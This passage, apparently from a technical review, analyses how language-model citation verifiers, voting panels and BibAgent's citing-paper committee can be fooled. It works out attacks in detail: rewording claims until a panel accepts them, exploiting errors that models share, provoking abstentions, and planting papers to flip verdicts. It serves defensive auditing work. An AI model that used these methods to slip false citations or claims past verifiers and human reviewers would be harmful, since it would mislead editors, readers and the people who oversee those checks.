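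Qian and Xing (2025) found in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* that calibrating on attacked examples can keep coverage close to its target over a range of attack strengths. This could help an operator who does not know exactly how strong an attacker will be. None of these methods has a published test on reworded citations, and Goo and colleagues leave adversarial inputs to future work.

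### How other systems abstain

Abdaljalil and colleagues give the most explicit abstention rule. Their system splits a claim into conditions, and a language model marks at least one of them as critical. An NLI model then compares every condition with each sentence of the evidence. The system refutes the claim if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, supports it if the evidence entails all of them, and otherwise returns "not enough information". This is close to the full check that Liu and colleagues recommend, as long as the language model marks the false part of the claim as critical. Otherwise, that part doesn't affect the verdict.

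A separate confidence score determines whether the system gives its verdict or abstains. For each critical condition, the system calculates the gap between the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score, then uses the *largest* gap as its confidence. One very clear condition can therefore make the whole claim look certain. In the false version of the walking trial that links sleep to blood pressure, the source plainly entails that regular walkers slept longer. If the NLI model also gave the false link a score just above its threshold, the system would support the claim with high confidence. Using the smallest gap would be safer but would cause more abstentions.

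The measured benefit of this rule is also smaller than Abdaljalil and colleagues suggest. They write that abstaining often halved the error rate, but this required many abstentions. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, withholding the least confident fifth of answers did not lower the error rate for any of the six models. The error rate rose from 44.0% for all answers to 46.3% for the answers that remained with Flan-T5, and from 51.5% to 56.0% with GPT-4o-mini. The results on SciFact are hard to use because a version of the system that ignored the evidence scored 100%, which suggests that nearly every claim in that test had the same label.

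A system may also abstain when its own output is inconsistent. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a fact-checker that compares a model's verdict with its assessment of each passage. In five cases, the model's reasoning correctly showed that a claim was false, but its verdict was "supported". The comparison caught all five errors but could only change the verdicts to abstentions. Deriving the verdicts from the passage assessments would have refuted all five claims. An attacker who only needs to avoid a flag would prefer an abstention to a refutation.

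The same paper shows that the model's reasons for abstaining vary with the material. On claims from Wikipedia, the model abstained when the evidence did not state the claim explicitly, even though human annotators had accepted an inference. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, half of its abstentions concerned the source of the evidence. An abstention threshold that works well on one kind of text may therefore do badly on another.

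The rule in Naboulsi's study treated abstentions as acceptances. When the language model re-examined the 6,852 confirmed citations, it returned "unverifiable" for 188, and these kept their earlier label of "real". In at least 45 of the 188, the model reported that it could not access the source.

*RefVerifier* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, a false accusation caused by missing text. For some paywalled papers, the tool retrieved only the first pages and returned "not supported" when it should have warned that it could not read the source. Most of the 11 people who tried the tool said they would recheck a "not supported" verdict, and most would not accept a "support" verdict without review either. If reviewers did both, they would have to check the citation whatever the verdict, so busy reviewers will probably skip some checks.

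The severity scale used by He and colleagues has no "undecidable" verdict, so a deceiver cannot aim for an abstention, but a doubtful claim may be graded as a minor error. Such fine distinctions may be unreliable. *GANDR* (2026) audits claims in legal answers with a tool that chooses among four verdicts, and the tool agreed with two annotators trained in law only 45.8% of the time. The tool did much better at simply flagging claims that needed attention. It caught 87.5% of the claims that the annotators questioned, and 80.2% of its flags were justified. An operator with similar results should send every flagged citation to a person and treat the specific label as a hint.

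### A review budget for 1,000 citations

The error rates from SciFact give a rough estimate of how much human work each verifier would create. Suppose a journal checks 1,000 citations and a person takes ten minutes to check each flag. Suppose also that 8% of the citations are unsupported, which is about the rate of major errors that Baethge and Jergas found in medicine. That makes 80 unsupported citations and 920 sound ones, if citations with minor errors count as sound.

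| Verifier | Flags to check | Unsupported citations caught | Unsupported citations missed | Sound citations flagged | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 137 | 43 | 37 | 94 | 23 |
| OpenScholar's checker | 537 | 73 | 7 | 464 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 570 | 73 | 7 | 497 | 95 |
| RAGAS | 722 | 77 | 3 | 645 | 120 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 770 | 78 | 2 | 692 | 128 |

AttrScore with its threshold recalibrated to 0.83 would catch 72 of the 80. If it flagged 46% of these citations too, that would mean about 460 checks, or 77 hours of work.

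The figure for sound citations flagged may be much too high. DeBERTa flagged three-quarters of the supported claims in SciFact, but only about 18% of all the citations in the sample of AI-written answers. Those answers may follow their sources' wording more closely, which would make support easier to recognize. In journal articles, claims with citations could resemble either set, so an operator should measure the rate on its own sample.

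The best choice also depends on how many flags people can check. Suppose the journal has 50 hours, enough for 300 checks. With AttrScore, the staff can check all 137 flags and use the other 163 checks on a random sample of the 863 citations that passed. The sample should turn up about 7 of the 37 that AttrScore missed, bringing the total caught to about 50. With GPT-4o, the staff can check only 300 of the 570 flags. If they choose at random and the journal prints the rest, they will catch about 38.

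Checking the lowest scores first would improve GPT-4o's total for ordinary mistakes. But if a deceiver had raised a claim's score to just below the threshold, that claim would be near the end of the queue, among the flags that nobody has time to check. The journal can avoid this by withholding flagged claims from print until they are checked, or by choosing some of its checks at random.

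## Combining several verifiers by vote

An operator who does not fully trust any one verifier can have several vote, which costs much less than human review. How much the vote helps depends on whether the verifiers make different mistakes, and a deceiver can search for the mistakes they share.

### The case for panels

The argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that each of *n* voters is right with probability *p*, that *p* is above one half, and that the voters err independently. The majority is then right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as *n* grows. For an odd number of voters,

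P(majority right) = Σ<sub>j>n/2</sub> C(*n*, *j*) *p*<sup>j</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>n−j</sup>

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* voters from *n*. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%.

If the voters always err on the same cases, a majority of nine is no more accurate than a single voter. If *p* is below one half, the theorem reverses, and adding independent voters makes the majority less accurate. Nine independent voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 27% of the time. A verifier can be right about most unsupported citations and still usually be wrong about one particular wording. For that wording, adding similar verifiers makes a false acceptance more likely.

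Early results with language models as judges of text were encouraging. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) presents Weaver, which gives weak verifiers different weights instead of equal votes. Weaver uses them to select the best of many answers to a question, so they only need to rank a correct answer above the others, whereas an auditor must accept or reject a single claim.

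### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how far real panels fall short of Condorcet's ideal. Nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did natural-language inference, the task citation verifiers also do. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labeled every item, and treated the most common human label as correct.

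Kohli calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges err on exactly the same items. On the first dataset, MNLI, the correlation averaged 0.391 across all 36 pairs. A formula from survey statistics converts this average into an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent voters that would provide as much information as the panel.

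The formula compares two variances. If *k* judges' errors each have variance *v* and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is (*v*/*k*)(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). For *n* independent judges it would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

This panel has 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. As *k* grows, that number approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6, so adding more judges of the same kind could never bring it to three.

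| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, since nobody can identify that judge without knowing the right answers. Verga and colleagues may have got a better result because they compared their panel with one large judge rather than with its own best member. The last column does not depend on which judge is used for comparison. It comes from simulations in which each judge kept its own error rates, including higher rates on items that people disagreed on, but erred independently of the others.

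Agreement among all nine judges was weaker evidence than it looks. They agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges would have been right on more than 99.9%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independence predicts fewer than one. The 90.9% accuracy rate implies that they all gave the same wrong label on 29 of those 51.

Not all of these shared errors would help a deceiver. About half of the mistakes on the 51 items were false reports of a contradiction, which would lead an auditor to flag the citation. Kohli's figures show that shared errors are common, but not how many would be false acceptances.

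The panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguous items are not the main cause of the correlation between judges. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the panel's score on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. No stable method of combining votes closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges on any dataset. Removing a judge often helped more. Six of the nine possible removals made the panel more accurate, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

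### Larger and newer panels

More judges did not help much either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three datasets and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine had. Under a different definition, based on how varied the judges' errors were compared with the full range of human labels, the same panels were worth 4.2 to 6.5 people, but that measure does not show how often a majority vote is right.

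Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found somewhat more independence in a different task, choosing the better of two AI-written answers. They made ten judges by giving five small open-weight models two prompts each. The average correlation between errors was 0.21, which gives 3.51 effective votes. They caution that this number measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

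Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports higher error correlations among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

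Using verifiers from different developers does not guarantee independent errors, and it may help less than an operator would hope. In Kohli's panel, models from the same developer had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that frontier judges from different providers shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

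*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found similar failures in law. When models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but counting votes does not show which one.

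The closest evidence on citations is much more limited. *L-MARS* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) audited citations in AI-written answers to bar exam questions. On 57 claims, two verifiers from different developers had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.66 on whether the source supported the claim. On a separate set of 65 claims, one of the verifiers had an agreement of only 0.46 with a person, partly because some web pages loaded for only one of them. On the 35 claims without this problem, agreement was 0.52. Verifiers would agree more with each other than with a person if models share mistakes that people do not make, but with so few claims, the difference between 0.66 and 0.52 could easily be due to chance.

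### How an attacker can use shared errors

These correlations describe natural errors, averaged over ordinary test items. An attacker can instead keep trying wordings until one passes. If all members of a panel wrongly accept the same 3% of wordings, at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds 78% of the time, the same as against a single verifier.

An attacker who rewords a citation until it is accepted needs more attempts when the verifiers make different errors. If a single verifier wrongly accepts 10% of wordings, the attacker needs ten attempts on average. If three such verifiers must all accept and their errors are independent, the average rises to 1,000, but it stays at ten if their errors are identical.

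An attack can also make a panel look more independent. Hossain and colleagues distinguish errors that most judges share from errors concentrated in a vulnerable subgroup. In the second case, the average correlation between judges can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. Suppose nine verifiers each wrongly accept a claim 10% of the time, independently. A majority of them does so 0.09% of the time. If an attacker finds a wording that always fools four of the nine, the majority is wrong whenever at least one of the other five errs, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%. An operator should therefore record which verifiers each successful test attack fooled, as well as the panel's overall correlation.

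If attackers cannot query the panel, their success depends on whether wording that fools one model also fools others. The best evidence comes from the fact-checking attacks described earlier. Ou and colleagues' rewrites kept between half and six-sevenths of their success rate against new systems. In Cen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1's complex rewrites fooled BERT about seven times as often as they fooled Gemma-7B, but they were not tuned to either verifier, so the gap shows a difference in vulnerability more than a failure to transfer. Nobody appears to have measured transfer for reworded citations.

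An operator could measure how often attacks transfer between verifiers by developing attacks against one verifier and counting how many also pass each of the others. If half do, requiring a second verifier to accept halves the attacker's success with each wording. But an attacker with five wordings that fool the first verifier would still get at least one past the second 97% of the time, if the results were independent. An attacker who can query the whole panel can develop wordings against all the verifiers directly, without relying on transfer.

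### Majority, unanimity and five runs of one model

Under a majority rule, a citation passes if more than half of the verifiers accept it. Under a unanimity rule, every verifier must accept it. An any-flag rule stops the citation if at least one verifier flags it. If verifiers can only accept or flag, the any-flag and unanimity rules give the same result. If they can also abstain, a citation with four acceptances and one abstention passes under any-flag but not under unanimity, so a deceiver who can provoke abstentions would prefer the any-flag rule.

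BibAgent's panel runs one model five times on the same claim and paragraphs. For any given citation, the runs are independent and each has the same probability *q* of accepting it. The table shows how often the citation passes if the auditor requires three, four or five acceptances.

| Chance that each run accepts (*q*) | At least three of five | At least four of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
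| 0.1 | 0.9% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 16.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 3.1% |
| 0.7 | 83.7% | 52.8% | 16.8% |
| 0.9 | 99.1% | 91.9% | 59.0% |

A majority vote mostly removes randomness. If the model leans toward the wrong verdict on a claim, more runs make that verdict more likely to win, so an attacker who raises *q* above 0.5 benefits from the vote. Requiring a unanimous vote to accept a claim makes the attack much harder at *q* = 0.5, but at *q* = 0.9 the false claim is still accepted 59% of the time.

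The table also applies to sound citations. If each run accepts a sound citation 90% of the time, requiring unanimity wrongly rejects 41% of them, while requiring four acceptances wrongly rejects 8%.

An average value of *q* can make unanimity look safer than it is. Suppose that the model accepts half of all unsupported claims with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.9. The average is 0.5, which implies that a unanimous vote of five would pass 3.1% of the claims. It would actually pass 29.5%, because it would pass 59% of the second group. Operators should therefore check how acceptances are distributed across claims, and attackers will look for the claims that the model accepts most often.

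Repeating the same check and taking a vote can add little. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had small language models check actions that an AI agent proposed, such as changing the structure of a database. The system carried out an unsafe action in 33.2% of cases with a single check, and in 33.3% with a majority vote over three runs of the same model on the same data.

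BibAgent's confidence floor of 0.6 adds little protection, because a three-to-two vote among its five runs meets it. If the runs can return only "supported" or "miscitation", at least three will always agree, so the floor never takes effect. It matters only when a third answer splits the vote, for example two, two and one.

A safer rule would require at least four acceptances for a citation to pass and send three-to-two votes to a person. This would have cut false acceptances at *q* = 0.5 from 50% to 19%. Some systems require unanimity where false acceptances are especially harmful. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies juries of models that accept AI-written database queries only when every model agrees, and MisciteBench kept only miscitations on which all its experts agreed.

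### Pairing a lenient verifier with a strict one

Verifiers on a mixed panel may differ greatly in strictness, which makes their votes hard to combine. In Goo and colleagues' comparison, the most lenient verifier, AttrScore, accepted 90% of supported claims and caught 54% of unsupported ones, while the strictest, DeBERTa, accepted 25% and caught 97%.

If both verifiers must accept a citation, the panel's false acceptance rate is at most 3%, which is the strict verifier's rate alone. The rate would be 1.4% if their errors were independent, and zero if they never erred on the same claim. But the panel also passes at most 25% of the sound citations, and possibly as few as 15%. Adding the lenient verifier can therefore lower the false acceptance rate by at most three percentage points, so the operator pays for a second model to get a result close to the strict model's own.

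If the auditor instead accepted a citation when either verifier accepted it, 90% to 100% of sound citations would pass, along with 46% to 49% of unsupported ones.

Sending only the disagreements to a person would still leave too many to review. The lenient verifier accepts and the strict one rejects at least 65% of all supported claims and at least 43% of all unsupported ones. In a batch of 1,000 citations with 80 unsupported, that means at least 632 disagreements. It makes more sense to adjust the thresholds until the verifiers are about equally strict before letting them vote. Their disagreements will then be more likely to reflect something about the citation.

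### Choosing models that err differently

An operator can choose a panel for diversity as well as accuracy. Li, Yu and Li examined every possible panel of five or seven from their 32 judges. They started with the most accurate individual judges and replaced one or two of them with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and its diversity by 25% to 56%, because it removed strong models that duplicated each other. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the small gains in accuracy may not carry over to new items.

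Hossain and colleagues also found that mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's errors more independent. The errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. A panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges was worth 3.83 independent votes, compared with 1.88 for the six frontier judges alone. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the majority of a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did best.

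Low correlation is less valuable when it comes from a weak model. For two judges with error rates *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>, the chance that both are wrong is

*e*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> + ρ √(*e*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>1</sub>) *e*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>2</sub>))

Two frontier judges with 8% error rates and an error correlation of 0.56 are both wrong 4.8% of the time. Replacing one with an open-weight judge that has a 34% error rate and an error correlation of 0.07 with the remaining judge lowers that rate only to 3.6%. It also lowers the share of cases in which both judges are right from 89% to 62%. A citation auditor that required both judges to agree would gain a little security from the replacement but send many more citations to human reviewers.

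Verifiers that use different methods may be a better source of diversity. A simple program that compares the numbers in the claim with those in the source would detect that 24 minutes had become 42 in the walking trial, however fluent the sentence around them. It would miss the change from "was associated with" to "lengthens", which a language model has a better chance of catching. A specialized check should be able to block a citation without a majority, since the other verifiers may be unable to detect that kind of error. The operator would need to measure each check's false flags, because every check that can block a citation alone adds its false flags to the panel's total.

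### Giving verifiers different evidence

Verifiers that read the same passage can share an error that has nothing to do with how they reason. Zheng and colleagues tested this in scenarios where an agent proposed an action after reading data that could be out of date. Two checks then had to approve the action. The first always used data from the same origin as the agent's, and the researchers varied the second check's model, its data source, or both.

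| Second check | Unsafe actions that both checks approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced wrong approvals by 41 percentage points, while changing the model reduced them by 11. The reason is clearest in the scenarios where the shared data was out of date. Two different models wrongly approved 81.7% of unsafe actions when both read that data, compared with 7.3% when one of them read an independent copy.

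Much of this benefit came from better information rather than voting. A single check that used only the independent source approved 37.3% of unsafe actions, and adding the first check lowered this only to 33.3%. When every source was degraded, even two different models with different sources approved 41.4%. Better information did not help in another test, on questions about financial tables. One model, which could not interpret the evidence, approved 17% of wrong answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one.

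The experiment used small models, accidental faults and no citations, so its percentages do not apply to citations crafted to deceive. The same mechanism still affects BibAgent, because all five runs of its reasoning model read the same three paragraphs. If the search misses the sentence that refutes a claim, more votes will not recover it. In the walking trial, the search might return the paragraphs on sleep but not the sentence saying that blood pressure fell no further in people who slept longer. All five runs could then accept the false relation for the same reason.

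An auditor could give one verifier the whole paper, or use a second search method that looks for limitations and contrary results. It could also read the paper from a second file, in case the software garbled a table in the first. A trial's registration or a retraction notice would be even more independent, but can only supplement the cited text, because outside evidence may show that a claim is true without showing that the cited source supports it. When the source is unreadable, the auditor can count the papers that cite it as votes, but those papers may have copied from one another.

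### Structured argument

An auditor can have its verifiers argue about the cases where they disagree instead of counting their votes. In *ARBITRA*, Jin and Shin (2026) built such a system for reports on cyberattacks. It identifies which techniques from a standard catalog a report describes. This resembles citation checking because the report's text must support each technique identified.

Three language models, each trained to look for a different kind of evidence, first read the whole report and propose techniques. One must quote an exact phrase, another must rule out a similar technique, and the third must reconstruct the order of events. The system accepts any technique that all three propose. For each of the others, the models write arguments for and against, and a separate orchestrator model scores the arguments from 0 to 1.

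ARBITRA combines the scores with an existing rule called DF-QuAD. In the simplest case, where nobody responds to anyone else's argument, the combined strength *S* of supporting arguments with scores *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>n</sub> is

*S* = 1 − (1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *s*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *s*<sub>n</sub>)

The combined strength *A* of the opposing arguments is calculated the same way. The claim's score starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.5 + 0.5(*S* − *A*), and the system accepts the claim if its final score is above a threshold, normally 0.5.

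In the walking trial example, the argument against the false relation would be that blood pressure fell no further in people who slept longer. Suppose this argument scores 0.9 and two weaker arguments in favor score 0.6 and 0.5. Then *S* is 0.8, the final score is 0.45, and the system rejects the claim. A third supporting argument that scored 0.6 would raise *S* to 0.92 and the final score to 0.51, and the claim would pass. Several mediocre arguments can thus outweigh one decisive fact, so a citation auditor that used this method would need to reject a clearly contradicted claim regardless of its score.

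Jin and Shin tested ARBITRA on 31 reports. Its F1 score was 0.649, compared with 0.573 when they replaced the argument stage with the best single verifier. Most of the difference came from accepting more of the techniques that the reports supported. The single verifiers already had high precision (most of what they accepted was correct). The advantage largely disappeared when the three models had no special training. The argument took a median of 146 seconds per report, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5 reading the report once, but it cost less because its models were cheaper.

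Jin and Shin also tested ARBITRA on reports they had manipulated by inserting false statements, mixing in passages from other reports, and rewording sentences to hide the techniques described. On average, ARBITRA's precision fell about half as much as that of frontier models working alone. These attacks changed the evidence, whereas someone who writes a deceptive citation usually changes only the claim. Jin and Shin also assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the system's models or prompts.

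For citations, ARBITRA's weakest point may be that it skips the debate when all three models accept a claim. This saves money, but wording that fools all three models goes unchallenged. An auditor could instead require at least one model to argue against every claim before it passes. The orchestrator is another weak point, because one model scores every argument and its errors affect the whole debate.

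### Adding people to the panel

People may add more independence than another model does. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models provided. Kohli drew the labels at random from each item's pool of 100 and treated the annotators as interchangeable, so the estimate does not capture habits that particular reviewers might share, such as trusting a well-known journal.

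A human reviewer who starts from the panel's explanation is also a less independent check, since they may read only the passage it quotes. Most auditors would send a person the cases on which the verifiers disagree. The reviewer should also check some unanimous acceptances, because these include any bad citations that fooled every verifier.

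## Judging a source that cannot be read from the papers that cite it

When a source is behind a paywall, the defenses described so far do not help much, because the verifier has no text to compare with the claim. The auditor can abstain, search the web for fragments of the source, or, as BibAgent's Evidence Committee does, infer what it contains from papers that cite it. Relying on citing papers lets a deceiver affect the verdict without rewording the claim, either by influencing those papers or by choosing a source that few papers cite.

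### How the Evidence Committee reaches a verdict

The committee works in six steps:

1. A language model restates what the audited paper attributes to the source as one self-contained claim, keeping every qualifier. If the citing sentence is unclear by itself, the model gets more of the surrounding text.
2. BibAgent looks up papers that cite the source in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work. It keeps those that have free full text and mention the source in the body of the paper. These papers are the witnesses.
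3. The model restates what each witness attributes to the source.
4. It sorts these statements into clusters, each about one aspect of the source, such as its method or a finding. For each cluster it writes one statement of what the members have in common.
5. BibAgent weights each cluster by the influence of the papers in it.
6. The model decides whether each cluster's statement entails the claim (a vote of +1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0).

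The influence of a paper *p* is

*I*(*p*) = 0.6 *C*(*p*) + 0.4 *V*(*p*)

Here *C* is the paper's citation rank among papers from the same field and year, and *V* is the rank of its journal, conference or preprint server within the field. Both run from 0 to 1, and BibAgent multiplies a preprint server's rank by 0.85 because nobody has peer-reviewed its papers. The weight of cluster *j*, written γ<sub>j</sub>, is the total influence of its papers divided by the total for all clusters. With *v*<sub>j</sub> as the cluster's vote, the final score is

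score = Σ<sub>j</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub> γ<sub>j</sub>

A score above 0.3 means "supported", a score below −0.3 means "miscitation", and anything between is "undecidable". BibAgent also abstains if it has fewer than six witnesses, if the clusters disagree too much, or if a separate confidence score is below 0.5.

Suppose the walking trial is behind a paywall and someone cites it for a difference of 42 minutes. One cluster of papers, with a total influence of 2, gives the correct figure of 24 minutes. Another, with an influence of 1, describes only how the trial recruited people. The score is −2/3, or −0.67, so the verdict is "miscitation".

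The neutral cluster pulls the score toward zero. If its influence were 5, the score would be −2/7, or about −0.29. The verdict would then be "undecidable", even though every paper that mentions the sleep result contradicts the claim. A false claim about a minor finding can therefore go unflagged when most papers cite the source for something else.

### What the tests measured

Li and colleagues tested the committee by withholding the text of the papers in MisciteBench. With five commercial models, it scored between 66.4% and 80.3%. The same models scored between 22.1% and 36.2% when they searched the web instead, often because they overinterpreted incomplete or loosely related fragments. Smaller models gained even more, with Qwen3 VL 8B rising from 2.1% to 54.2%.

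The comparison with web search is more informative than the scores themselves, because an item counts as a success if any of three attempts succeeds. GPT-5's score of 80.3% could mean it succeeds on as few as 42% of individual attempts, if the attempts were independent and the items equally hard.

The test covered only the 3,810 surface errors, which a reader could refute from one passage of the source. Li and colleagues left out the deep errors because papers that cite a source may not contain enough information to settle them. The committee's results are therefore weak evidence about the subtler miscitations that a deceiver would probably prefer. Like the benchmark's other results, they also don't measure how often sound citations are flagged.

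The benchmark's sources are also unusually well cited, and the minimum of six citing papers comes from tests on an even more select group. Li and colleagues took 62 sources for which at least 25 papers described the relevant aspect, ran the committee on smaller samples of those papers, and found that accuracy leveled off at about six. But six papers drawn from a large literature may be more reliable than the only six that cite an obscure source.

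The rule also differs from the experiment because it counts all witnesses, while the experiment varied the number of papers in the most heavily weighted cluster. A source with six witnesses meets the minimum even if only one of them discusses the finding in question.

### Outnumbering the honest papers

Suppose that an honest cluster with a total influence of 3.0 contradicts a false claim, and no other papers cite the source. The score is −1, so BibAgent reports a miscitation. Someone then arranges for six papers, each with an influence of 0.4, to describe the source as the false claim does. Their total influence is 2.4, and the score becomes

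(2.4 − 3.0) / (2.4 + 3.0) = −0.11

The verdict changes from "miscitation" to "undecidable" because the planted papers make the literature look divided, even if they don't outnumber the other citing papers.

An influence of 0.4 is not hard to reach. A preprint in the 21st percentile for citations, on a server in the 80th percentile, would score 0.6 × 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.85 × 0.80, or about 0.40.

BibAgent abstains automatically when a paywalled source has five or fewer usable witnesses, so a deceiver can often get that verdict by citing such a source, without planting any papers. If the source is so obscure that it has no witnesses, six planted papers would make up the whole committee. The published procedure removes duplicate papers but does not check whether witnesses share authors with each other or with the audited paper. It also doesn't mention excluding the audited paper, which could become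 a witness to its own claim once OpenAlex lists it.

### A confidence score that one cluster cannot reach

The confidence score is meant to prevent verdicts that rest on thin or divided evidence. Li and colleagues define it as

confidence = |score| × min(1, *n*/6) × (1 − *H*) × *a*

where *n* = 1 / Σ<sub>j</sub> γ<sub>j</sub><sup>2</sup> is the effective number of clusters. *H* measures how evenly the weight is split among entailment, contradiction and neutrality, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for an equal three-way split. The last factor, *a*, is the agreement among repeated runs of the model that compares the clusters with the claim.

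If one cluster has all the weight, *n* is 1 and the confidence is at most 1/6 (about 0.17). BibAgent would then have to abstain even if a hundred papers in that cluster contradicted the claim, because the formula counts clusters, not papers. Adding clusters about other aspects raises *n*, but it also lowers the score and raises *H*, so the confidence never exceeds 1/6 as long as only one cluster bears on the claim. The confidence can reach 0.5 only if at least three clusters of similar weight all support the claim or all contradict it, which should be rare if each cluster covers a different aspect.

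This does not fit the reported results. Li and colleagues found an average confidence above 0.8 once the main cluster had six or more papers, and a system that nearly always abstained could not have scored 80%. Their software probably uses a different formula from the printed one. An operator should find out which formula the software uses before relying on it.

Perhaps *n* is meant to be the effective number of papers. The table applies that version to the attack above, assuming that the honest cluster has six papers with an influence of 0.5 each and that repeated runs always agree.

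| Planted papers | Score | Confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | Miscitation |
| 1 | −0.76 | 0.51 | Miscitation |
| 2 | −0.58 | 0.31 | Undecidable |
| 6 | −0.11 | 0.04 | Undecidable |
| 14 | +0.30 | 0.12 | Undecidable |
| 54 | +0.76 | 0.50 | Supported |

If the verdict depended only on the score, 14 planted papers would be enough for "supported". The confidence rule raises this number to 54, which is a real obstacle. But it also lowers the number needed for an abstention from five to two, so the rule is conservative only in that it protects authors.

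An attacker could use the same arithmetic against an honest author. If the honest cluster supported a true claim, two planted papers contradicting it would be enough to stop the auditor from clearing it.

### Errors that citing papers share

The committee can also be wrong when nobody is trying to deceive it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can repeat collective misconceptions, which arise easily when authors take their description of a source from another paper without reading the source itself.

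Suppose that each of six citing papers has a 17% chance of misdescribing the source, about the error rate that Baethge and Jergas found in medicine. If the errors are independent, at least four of the six papers are wrong only 0.9% of the time, and those papers would seldom all make the same mistake. If five of the descriptions were copied from the sixth, all six are wrong 17% of the time. Partial copying falls between these extremes. For example, if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the six papers are worth only 1.7 independent votes.

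If an influential review reported that the walking trial "showed that evening walks lengthen sleep", and later papers repeated this, the committee would support the overstated causal claim. It might also flag an author who had read the trial and correctly wrote that it did not establish a cause.

Weighting by influence can make this worse. A review with an influence of 0.95 outweighs three careful papers at 0.3 each. Li and colleagues warn that the weights could amplify prestige bias and suggest exploring alternatives.

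Limits on a finding are also likely to disappear. The model that writes each cluster's statement has instructions to keep qualifiers but to include only what the papers have in common. If only some papers mention that the walkers were aged 65 to 80, the statement may leave out the age range. Without that limit, it would match the committee's evidence exactly.

### Coordinated citation in practice

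Citations are for sale. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe posing as a fictional author and buying 50 citations. Richardson (2025) reported an advertisement offering 100 Google Scholar citations for 300 US dollars.

Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, examined 2,988 papers from five accounts on ResearchGate, a site where researchers can upload papers without review. They found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. One beneficiary had received 224 of 436 citations from such groups. A citation network of almost 35,000 high-energy physics papers had 309 such groups, but most were very small, and some appeared only because that dataset omits references to papers outside it.

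These uploads would have trouble getting onto BibAgent's committee, which accepts full text only from publishers, institutional repositories and vetted preprint servers. Many were also close to nonsense, so they would be poor evidence of what a source says. Other coordinated papers are more of a concern, such as those in The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations*, which describes a network that used language models to rephrase legitimate research and post it on preprint servers.

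Paper mills, which fabricate manuscripts and sell them to researchers, also get papers into established venues. In *Opening Pandora's box*, Pirelli (2026) matched 2,062 papers in 366 IEEE conference proceedings to titles that sellers had advertised on social media. These made up 23.5% of the papers in one conference.

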